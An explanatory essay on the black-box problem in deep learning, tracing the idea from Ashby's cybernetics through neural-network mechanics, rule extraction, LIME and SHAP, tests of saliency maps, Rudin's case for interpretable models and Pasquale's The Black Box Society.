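# The black-box problem in deep learning: why people struggle to understand what is inside a neural network

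## Black boxes and the parts of a neural network

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people know, but whose workings they either cannot see or do not understand. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly refers to deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and translation programs. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a very large set of numbers. These numbers are set by an automatic procedure called training, not by a programmer. Training adjusts them until the network does well on a large stock of examples. The black-box problem is that engineers can print out every number afterwards and often still cannot explain why the network gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the research that tries to solve this problem by explaining in human terms what a network computes.

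The problem has practical consequences. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a network may want a reason, and a developer wants some assurance that a model that behaved well in tests will behave well elsewhere. The idea of a black box is older than deep learning, and some of the confusion about neural networks comes from the term's earlier meaning.

### The black box of cybernetics

The idea of a black box came from electrical engineering. In the 1950s and 1960s, cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in animals and machines, adopted and broadened it. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) traces the concept through their papers, where it ranges from a simple scheme of inputs and outputs to digital models of the human brain.

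The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the black-box problem. It starts with an engineer who is given a sealed box with terminals. He may apply any voltage he likes to the input side and observe whatever he can on the output side, and he has to deduce what he can about the contents. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair.

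The engineer collects only a dated record of input and output states, which Ashby calls the protocol. One of his examples is a box with two input settings, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. An observer watches it for seventeen steps and then sorts the record. With the input at α, f stays at f, g and h go to j, and j goes to f. With the input at β, f and h go to h, and j goes to f. No step contradicts another, so the observer has a table that predicts the box's next state. The table has no entry for g under β, and nobody can find it out, because g appeared only once, at the very beginning, and no input setting brings it back.

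Everything anyone can learn about such a box comes from rearranging the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". The box's behaviour therefore does not determine what is inside. Ashby illustrates this with Claude Shannon's result about relays, which are switches operated by an electric current. Suppose a circuit conducts if and only if relays X and Y are both on. An engineer can wire such a circuit in indefinitely many ways, and nobody can find out which wiring the box contains by testing it from outside.

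The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge later turned the approach into a general mathematical theory. In *A General Black Box Theory*, Bunge (1963) treats a box's response as a function, generally nonlinear, of the stimulus it receives, and applies this to physical, biological and social systems. He called the theory superficial because it leaves out the box's structure, and he built it partly to show the limits of the black-box approach.

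Ashby concluded that all real objects are black boxes, even a bicycle, where every link between pedal and wheel is in plain view. Nobody sees the forces that hold the metal together, and a child learns to ride without knowing about them. But if the term covers every object, it can't explain why a neural network is more of a puzzle than a bicycle. The example is still useful because it shows why the missing knowledge does no harm. A mechanic who has never heard of interatomic forces can say what will happen if the chain snaps, because chains and cogs make up a level of description at which the bicycle is predictable without any mention of atoms.

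Ashby put this idea precisely. Knowledge can be partial and still complete in itself. Someone who knows only the rules for odd and even numbers, such as odd times odd is odd, knows very little about multiplication but can say whether any product will be odd or even. Someone who has memorised only 2 × 2, 2 × 4, 4 × 2 and 4 × 4 lacks this completeness, because 2 × 4 gives 8, and 4 × 8 is not among the products they know. When a system is too large for an observer to take in, Ashby's advice is to "give up any ambition to know the whole system" and to look for partial knowledge of the odd-and-even kind. But if the observer groups the wrong states together, a perfectly regular machine will look erratic. The underlying question in most of the argument about black boxes in AI is whether a trained neural network has a description of this kind, short enough for a person to hold in mind and good enough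 to predict with.

### No access, and access without understanding

The bomb-sight and the overwhelming system are different predicaments, and people now use "black box" for both.

In one case the observer has no access to the inside. Many commercial AI models are available only through a company's interface. The customer sends and receives text, while the numbers that produce the answer stay on the company's machines. Like Ashby's engineer, the customer has only the protocol to go on.

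In the other case, the observer has access to the system's internals but does not understand them. Some developers publish all the numbers that make up a model, and anyone with enough disk space can download them. The owner of a copy can stop the calculation at any point, read the intermediate results, change a number and run it again. Ashby's limit on what an outsider can learn does not apply here, because the owner can inspect the whole mechanism, but the owner may still have no idea why the model answered as it did.

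A neural network can be opaque to people who lack access to it and to people who have access but cannot understand it. The engineers of a company that keeps its model private have full access, but they have the same difficulty understanding it as a stranger who has downloaded a public model. It therefore helps to treat opacity as a relation between a system and a particular person who does not know its workings or cannot follow them. A court order or a change of policy can quickly give people access to a model, but it will not help them understand it. The law professor Frank Pasquale, whose 2015 book *The Black Box Society* did much to spread the term, wrote mainly about firms that keep their methods secret. Pointing out that all of a network's numbers are visible answers a complaint about secrecy, but not a complaint that the network is hard to understand.

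### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called a bias. It then applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. *Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), a chapter of a standard textbook, gives max(0, z) as the default rule, which keeps the sum z if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training sets their values.

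Neurons that work side by side form a layer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, described the most common arrangement as a layer of input neurons that carry the raw information, a layer of "hidden" neurons, and a layer of output neurons. Each weight determines how strongly one neuron influences another. A deep network has many hidden layers in a row.

The smallest network worth studying has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and has to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single weighted sum cannot do this. When x₁ is 0, raising x₂ must raise the output; when x₁ is 1, raising x₂ must lower it; and one fixed weight on x₂ cannot do both. The best that a weighted sum can manage, if large mistakes count more heavily than small ones, is to output 0.5 every time. With two hidden neurons the task becomes easy. Goodfellow and his co-authors give a solution, in which the neurons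 have no names; "counter" and "both-on" describe what they do:

- counter = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)
- both-on = max(0, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)
- output = 1·counter − 2·both-on + 0

| x₁ | x₂ | Counter | Both-on | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The counter adds up the inputs that are on. Its total is the right answer in three cases, but when both inputs are on, it is 2 and the answer should be 0. The both-on neuron is zero except in that case, when the output subtracts its value twice to get 0. A reader can state the purpose of each of the network's nine parameters. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams use the same task to show how hidden neurons help. Once the network has a feature that detects when both inputs are on, the problem is no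 longer hard.

Shannon's point about relays also applies here. A difference network adds the outputs of two neurons, one that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another that computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The result is again 0, 1, 1, 0. The first neuron detects "x₁ on and x₂ off" and the second detects the reverse, so the network never counts anything. On the four permitted inputs, nobody could tell it from the counting network without looking inside.

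A person wrote down both of these solutions, but training finds the numbers by gradient descent. Suppose that the counting network is right in every number except the last weight, v, which is −1 when it should be −2. For the input (1, 1) it now outputs 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. Let the error be the average of the squared mistakes over the four examples. The other three mistakes are zero, so the error is (2 + v)²/4, which is 0.25 when v = −1. The slope of the error there is 0.5, which means that a small increase in v raises the error by about half as much. Gradient descent therefore decreases v by the slope times a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.5, v goes to −1.25 and the error drops to about 0.14. Further steps bring v as close to −2 as needed.

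In real training, all the parameters change at once, and the weights start from small random values. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described an efficient way to calculate the slopes for every weight in a network, including those that feed hidden neurons. They reported that the hidden neurons came to represent features of the task that nobody had specified. These neurons are called "hidden" because the training examples specify what the output should be but not what the layers in between should do.

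Goodfellow and his co-authors warn that gradient descent would usually not arrive at clean whole numbers like theirs. If we multiply the counter's incoming weights and bias by 0.8 and the both-on neuron's by 1.6, then change the output weights to 1.25 and −1.25 to compensate, the network still computes exactly the same function on every possible input. But a reader who sees 0.8, 1.6, −1.6 and 1.25 without this explanation has to work to recognize the counting.

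### What changes in a language model

A language model is a network that takes a piece of text and estimates what comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other parameters. The model then passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has an attention step and a block of neurons.

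Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The model uses each token's list to compute three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the token's own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into shares that sum to one. (For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the shares are about 88 and 12 per cent.) The model then adds up the values in those proportions and adds the result to the token's own list. Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own weights.

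The block of neurons that follows works like the two-neuron example. It computes weighted sums, applies an activation function and a second set of weights, and again adds the result to the token's list. The block processes each token separately, so in a text that begins "The keys to the cabinet", whatever information about "keys" makes "are" a likelier continuation than "is" has to reach the last token through attention. After the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next one.

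As before, gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, using an enormous quantity of text. The error is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next in the text. Developers usually then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers.

OpenAI published the dimensions of GPT-3, its 2020 model, and they give an idea of scale, though newer models have long since overtaken it. Each token's list has 12,288 entries. The model has 96 layers, each with a block of 49,152 neurons, which makes about 4.7 million neurons. Each neuron has 12,288 incoming weights and 12,288 outgoing ones, compared with the counter's two incoming and one outgoing. The model has about 175 billion parameters.

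The two networks differ in more than size. In the counting network, each connection has the same strength for every input, while attention recomputes its shares for each text, so how much one token influences another depends on what the text says. The name "counter" was easy to find because the job was small and known, but nobody wrote down the larger network's task in advance. OpenAI's engineers chose the number of layers, the order of the steps, the training text and the measure of error. They did not choose any of the 175 billion values, and no document lists the features that the neurons ended up detecting. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that people see as unrelated, so we can't safely assume that each neuron detects only one feature.

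### Four things that "inspecting" can mean

Researchers who disagree about whether neural networks can be inspected may have different activities in mind. There are at least four, listed below roughly from easiest to hardest for a large model.

1. Reading the numbers. Anyone who has the weights can look up any parameter, and can run the model and look up any activation. This is possible for every network on a person's own computer, and it settles little by itself: the tidy and the rescaled versions of the counting network have different numbers and do the same thing.

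2. Working out an output by hand. A person takes an input and follows the arithmetic to the end, as the table above does in four rows. The degree to which people can do this with a model is its simulatability. For GPT-3 nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding, as in the counting network, with a few further formulas such as the one for the attention shares. But it takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token.

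3. Summarising what the model does. "It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1" is shorter than the calculation and true to it. A summary can also describe the steps inside, and then it has to say more, because the counting network and the difference network behave alike on the four inputs and get there differently.

4. Predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs. Here a person says in advance, without running the model on each case, what it will do across a range of inputs that nobody has tried. Set both inputs of the little networks to 0.5. The counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. The one-line summary was correct for both on everything they had met, and it gives no hint of this. Someone who knew how each network reached its answers could have seen it coming.

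A computer can work out a model's outputs for as many inputs as anyone supplies, but this does not provide predictions of the fourth kind. Ashby made a similar remark about star clusters. An astronomer who asks what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do, and gets an answer, receives volumes of numerical tables, when he wanted to know whether the cluster would shrink to a ball or spread out into a disc. The owner of a language model might want to know whether any message could make it reveal a customer's password, and even a large number of examples in which it did not would leave that question open.

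## Replacing a network with rules or a simpler model, from the 1990s

Researchers were calling neural networks black boxes when the networks were still tiny. Baron used the term in an early survey, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, because nobody could explain the networks' decisions. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explanation. The first remedy was to replace the network with something readable, often a set of if-then rules that a doctor or a loan officer could check line by line.

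### Extracting rules

Suppose a neuron in a bank's network has four inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights are 2 for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 1 for savings and −2 for missed payments. The bias is −2.5, so the neuron is active when the weighted inputs add up to more than 2.5.

A rule for this neuron is a list of conditions that guarantee it will be active, whatever the other inputs are. To test the rule "has a job and owns a home", we assume the worst about the inputs it leaves out, which means no savings and some missed payments. The sum is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the rule fails. If we add "no missed payments", the sum is at least 4 and the rule holds. Four rules hold and have no condition to spare:

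- job, home and savings
- job, home and no missed payments
- job, savings and no missed payments
- home, savings and no missed payments

The sign of an input's weight determines whether a rule should require a yes or a no for that input, so each candidate rule either includes that condition or leaves it out. Four inputs therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 candidates, and each additional input doubles the number. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 candidates, and with 40 there are more than a trillion. These counts are for one neuron, and in a network the rules for later neurons have to build on the rules for earlier ones.

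A clever search can skip most of the candidates, but the rules that hold may still be too many to read. If a neuron has 20 equal inputs and any ten of them will activate it, a complete list has 184,756 rules. The right vocabulary makes the description short, as it did with Ashby's odd and even numbers. "At least ten of these 20" replaces the whole list, and researchers call this an m-of-n rule. The bank's neuron also follows one, since it is active when at least three of the four favourable conditions hold.

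Researchers disagreed about how close the field was to success. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, argued that only a proper technique had been missing, and reported extracted rules about as accurate and compact as decision trees, which are charts of questions that lead to a classification. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), were less impressed with existing methods. They had found that methods limited to plain lists of conditions usually produced far too many rules for anyone to follow. They also pointed out that Thrun's method, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, could check a proposed m-of-n rule against a network but could not search for a concise set of rules.

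Their own program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree without using the network's weights. It can submit any case to the network, real or invented, and record the network's classification. It first replaces the labels on the training examples with the network's classifications, because the tree has to imitate the network, including its mistakes. It then adds one question at a time to the tree, starting with the branch that accounts for the most disagreement with the network. For example, if 40 per cent of all cases reach a branch and the tree disagrees with the network on a tenth of them, that branch scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that only 10 per cent of cases reach, but where the tree disagrees with the network on half of them, scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and is extended first.

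At each branch, TREPAN finds the question that best separates cases by the network's classifications, then tries to improve it by turning it into an m-of-n question. Programs that grow a tree from data alone run short of examples in the lower branches, but TREPAN can generate more. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and compared them with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data.

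| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network | Questions in the tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155 / 10 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

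TREPAN worked well on the networks it was tested on, which had a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. Its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and on protein-coding DNA its tree of ten questions beat C4.5's tree of 155. But on the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed about one case in seven, and in those cases the tree explains a prediction that the network didn't make. Craven and Shavlik also used a tree's size to estimate how well people would understand it, which is not the same as testing it with readers.

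TREPAN is a black-box method in Ashby's sense because it uses only a network's inputs and outputs. Its tree can summarise what the network does, but it can't show the steps the network takes. The counting network and the difference network differed in those steps.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, 9,847 to build the models and 4,352 to test them. One model was a neural network with eight hidden neurons and about 600 weights, and another had only ten parameters. The researchers described the network as difficult to inspect and to correct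 with medical knowledge.

Cooper and his colleagues used each model to identify the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death, then counted how many of them had died. About 11 per cent of all the test patients died, but among the 30 per cent that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent did. When the researchers varied the share of patients selected from 10 to 60 per cent, the death rates for the eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other.

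The network had a larger advantage by another measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Caruana, Lou and colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that on one of the project's datasets, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.77. On the dataset with 14,199 patients, the gap was about 0.02. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

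The reason was that a program that learned if-then rules from the same data had produced a rule linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors on the project about it. According to the AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the case, the doctors said that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals took asthma so seriously that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger.

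Cooper and his colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients, whose risk was low because they were in hospital. No accuracy test on these records could have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Rating asthma patients as low risk would have made a model more accurate on these records.

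Logistic regression had the same fault, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. The researchers also knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They decided against using it because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and his colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive unusually aggressive treatment. If the network had wrongly learned that pregnancy lowered a patient's risk, this would not have been obvious from its 600 weights.

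Caruana and his colleagues then tried to keep the readability without giving up the accuracy. Their model adds up a separate score for each feature of the patient, and a few more for pairs of features:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + scores for pairs

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so a doctor can see on a graph where risk rises with age. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of death, and one more point raises this to about 23 per cent. On the pneumonia data, the model recovered most of the network's advantage, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma graph again showed lower risk for patients with asthma, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, two patterns that the 1990s project had missed.

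The pneumonia model has 56 such terms, few enough for a doctor to go through. The same method applied to hospital readmissions produced a model with more than 4,000. For that model, Caruana and his colleagues discussed only three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. Each term was still readable by itself, but the model was too long for the kind of checking that had seemed so valuable after the asthma rule was found.

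### Explaining one decision at a time

Many organisations preferred to keep a complicated model and explain its individual decisions afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. The best-known methods are LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Both need only the model's outputs.

A small loan model shows how they work. Let a be an applicant's income above $30,000, and b the applicant's debt above $5,000, both in thousands of dollars. The model computes

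score = 50 + 2a − b − 0.1ab

and the bank lends at 70 points or more. The last term means that extra income helps less when the applicant is in debt. Someone with an income of $50,000 and debts of $15,000 has a = 20 and b = 10. The score is 50 + 40 − 10 − 20 = 60, and the bank refuses the loan. We can read this formula, but suppose that the applicant cannot.

LIME makes up variants of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the real case. With $1,000 more income the score is 61, and with $1,000 less it is 59. With $1,000 more debt it is 57, and with $1,000 less it is 63. A straight-line formula fits these four results exactly: start at 60, add 1 point for each extra $1,000 of income, and subtract 3 for each extra $1,000 of debt. By this formula, the applicant could reach 70 by paying off about $3,300 of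 debt or by earning $10,000 more. In practice LIME uses many more variants. It makes variants of a text by removing words, and of a photograph by blanking out patches.

The formula is reliable only for applicants similar to this one. For someone with debts of $5,000, another $1,000 of income adds 2 points instead of 1.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team. It compares the real applicant with a baseline, such as a typical applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $5,000, who scores 50. We change the typical applicant into the real one, one feature at a time, and record how much each change moves the score. The order of the changes can affect the results, so we try every order and average them for each feature.

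| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then debt | 50 to 90: +40 | 90 to 60: −30 |
| Debt, then income | 40 to 60: +20 | 50 to 40: −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +30 | −20 |

The two values add up to +10, the difference between the applicant's 60 and the typical applicant's 50. Income has the larger Shapley value, but LIME gave debt the larger weight. Both calculations are correct, because SHAP divides up the difference from the baseline while LIME estimates the effect of a small change. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan needs LIME's estimate.

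The result also depends on the baseline. If the typical applicant had an income of $50,000 and debts of $5,000, income would get 0 and debt −30 for the same person and model. SHAP usually averages over many people from the training data, which makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary but harder to see. As in rule extraction, each added feature doubles the number of combinations the model has to score, from four with two features to more than a million with 20, so for most models the software has to estimate the values.

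### Tests of post-hoc explanations

A common post-hoc explanation for image classifiers is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the result. People had mostly judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a more demanding test, in which they deliberately damaged the network and checked whether the map changed.

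In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until nothing the network had learned remained. They redrew the map after each step. In the other test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. It could memorise more than 95 per cent of the training pictures, but on new pictures it did no better than guessing. In both tests, a map that explains what a network has learned should look very different from the map for the normally trained network.

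Some maps passed the test by changing as the researchers destroyed more of the network. These included the simplest kind, which shows how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and a coarser method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of the simplest map that discards negative slopes, failed. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and involves no training.

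Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. For each pixel, this method adds up the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the pixel and its blank counterpart. The shape of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the verdict lost all resemblance to the original almost at once. The multiplication carries the image's shapes into the map, so a person sees a bird whether or not the network can recognise one.

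These failures may be partly due to the images used in the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the test that combines several objects in one image, so that the experimenter controls where the relevant pixels are. Guided Backpropagation passes that version, so its maps depend on the network for at least some images. But on an ordinary photograph, a person can't tell by eye whether a map reflects anything the network learned.

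Shapley values may not show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the score, and testing with better pictures would not fix this. In the loan example, the calculation used the model's score at only four points, where a is 0 or 20 and b is 0 or 10. Suppose we add the term 0.1a(20 − a) to the formula. The term is zero when a is 0 or 20, so the scores at the four points and the Shapley values stay the same. But an extra $1,000 of income, which raises the applicant's score in the original model, now lowers it from 60 to 58.9. Income still has a Shapley value of +30 in both models.

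Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this weakness is general. Their theorem covers every method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose values add up to the difference from the baseline and which gives each feature the value it would get alone when features do not interact. For any two ways a model might respond to a small change in a feature, a flexible enough class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, contains a model that responds in each way, and the method gives the feature the same value in both models.

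A person who sees only the value therefore cannot be sure of doing better than chance. For example, if a method for deciding whether more income helps or hurts is right at least 80 per cent of the time for every model in which it hurts, the theorem implies that the method is right at most 20 per cent of the time for some models in which it helps. Someone who ignored the value and answered "hurts" at random 80 per cent of the time would do equally well.

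Because a worst-case theorem may not describe the networks people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and checked the explanations against the networks' responses. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better on tabular data, but on images every method they tried was about as good as chance. They also proved that even for a very simple family of formulas with a single input, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one group of correlated features can make attribution to single features fail even in an extremely simple function, though it also proves a positive result for attribution to groups.

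Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, someone who wonders whether a higher income would help can raise the income in the application and look at the score. This is the method of Ashby's engineer, and it answers a precise question about one case without any explanation.

### Rudin's case for simple models

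Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should stop explaining black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high. She reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always agreed with the original model, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing it.

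Even a simpler model that matches every output of the original may not explain it, because it can produce the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can approximate a score that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations.

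She proposes to use a model that people can read from the start. One of her examples predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of the following is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects the predictions for at least 0.5% of the training cases. The search is hard for the same reason as rule extraction, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without trying them. It can prove that no other list does better by this measure, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data behind the example.

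*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5 per cent for CORELS lists and 66.0 per cent for COMPAS over ten test sets. Results varied by almost two points between test sets, so the two are about equally accurate. Both raise false alarms more often for black people than for white people, and the short list is no fairer than COMPAS in this respect, but a defendant's lawyer can see what it counts and argue about it. The list is also harder to miscalculate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain a mistake.

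The comparison is weak evidence about deep learning because COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin says it would probably be readable if the company published it. The courts lacked access to the model, and the tie shows that using an unpublished model gained them no accuracy.

Rudin has broader evidence for her view that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth. In a 2018 contest on credit data, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it. A team that included Rudin entered a readable model instead, and she reports that this did not reduce accuracy. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct. The eight pneumonia models that were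 within a percentage point of each other are also consistent with her view.

In other results in this section, networks did better than simpler models. Craven and Shavlik's networks beat ordinary decision trees by 3 to 13.5 percentage points, and on one pneumonia dataset the network did far better than logistic regression. How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model seems to depend on the data and on how much effort has gone into the model. Rudin claims only that a trade-off between accuracy and readability is not *necessary*, and that there is often none when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. All of these comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, so they do not establish how simple models would compare with the networks of 2026.

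Rudin also gives a reason to expect simple models to do well. A limited set of data usually allows many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. She calls such a collection a Rashomon set, and if it is large enough, it probably includes some simple models. This argument makes a simple model plausible but doesn't guarantee one for any particular task. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat a related fact as a source of opacity: training is sensitive to the random weights it starts from, which makes its course hard to understand. Rudin considers the variety of good models useful because it lets experts choose one they can understand.

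### Images and language

One reply to Rudin is that people mostly use deep learning on images and language, where the data do not come as meaningful quantities. A defendant's age means the same thing in every case, but the pixel in row 40 and column 60 may be part of an eye in one photograph and part of the sky in the next, so a short rule about that pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts that short lists of pixels make no sense and that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting, where an occasional error does little harm.

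For images, Rudin proposes a network with a readable last step. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. In one example, it labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training set. These comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the label, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. But everything before the last step, including turning pixels into something that can be compared, is still done by an ordinary deep network, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched the throat but not which property of the throat made it a match.

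Rudin gives no example of a readable model for language. A substitute for a language model would need readable features for whatever can matter in a text, such as grammar, facts and tone, and readable rules for combining them. Nobody has a list of such features, and researchers later began looking for them inside the networks, with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Rudin also suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A court could apply such a law to a risk score like COMPAS, but there is no readable model to compare a chatbot with.

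## Pasquale's The Black Box Society and the spread of the term, from 2015

Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, described how internet and finance companies gather data about people and then score and rank them by secret methods. These people cannot look inside the systems at all, whereas the researchers who extracted rules from neural networks could look at every weight. According to *Interview on the Black Box Society* (Joseph and Pasquale, 2014), the project took ten years and began when Pasquale collected stories from people who felt that Google had treated them unfairly, for instance by dropping their site from its results.

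### A recorder and a sealed system

Pasquale chose the metaphor because it has two meanings. A black box can be a recording device, like the data recorders in planes, trains and cars, or a system with mysterious workings, like the sealed box in Ashby's example. He thinks most people now live with both kinds. Companies record what people read, buy and search for, but those people cannot find out where the records go or what happens as a result. Pasquale compares this to a one-way mirror.

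Pasquale concentrates on reputation, search and finance. Reputation includes credit scores and the less familiar ratings that employers buy, such as one that marks a worker as "high cost" without anyone telling her. Search includes the rankings that determine which websites, restaurants and videos people come across. In finance, his main concern is the banks whose hidden risks contributed to the 2008 crisis. He asks whether a credit card company should be allowed to raise a couple's interest rate because they went to marriage counselling, and whether it should have to tell them.

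Pasquale concedes that few people understand their car's engine, but they can judge whether the car gets them where they want to go, much as Ashby's child can ride a bicycle without knowing physics. Someone rated as a bad risk by a lender's program can't check the rating this way. The lender keeps its method secret, and because it refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the person would have repaid it.

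In an endnote, Pasquale mentions another use of the term, from the philosophy of science, for a result that people accept without asking where it came from, as chemists write H₂O without citing Lavoisier. One of his aims was to raise enough questions about companies' scores and rankings that the public would stop accepting them this way.

### Opacity that someone could remedy

Pasquale names three strategies for keeping a black box closed. Real secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty to keep quiet, such as a bank employee's duty not to tell friends about a customer's balance. Obfuscation is an attempt to hide something after secrecy has failed. For example, a firm that has to answer a request for information might deliver 30 million pages so that the investigator wastes months looking for the few that matter.

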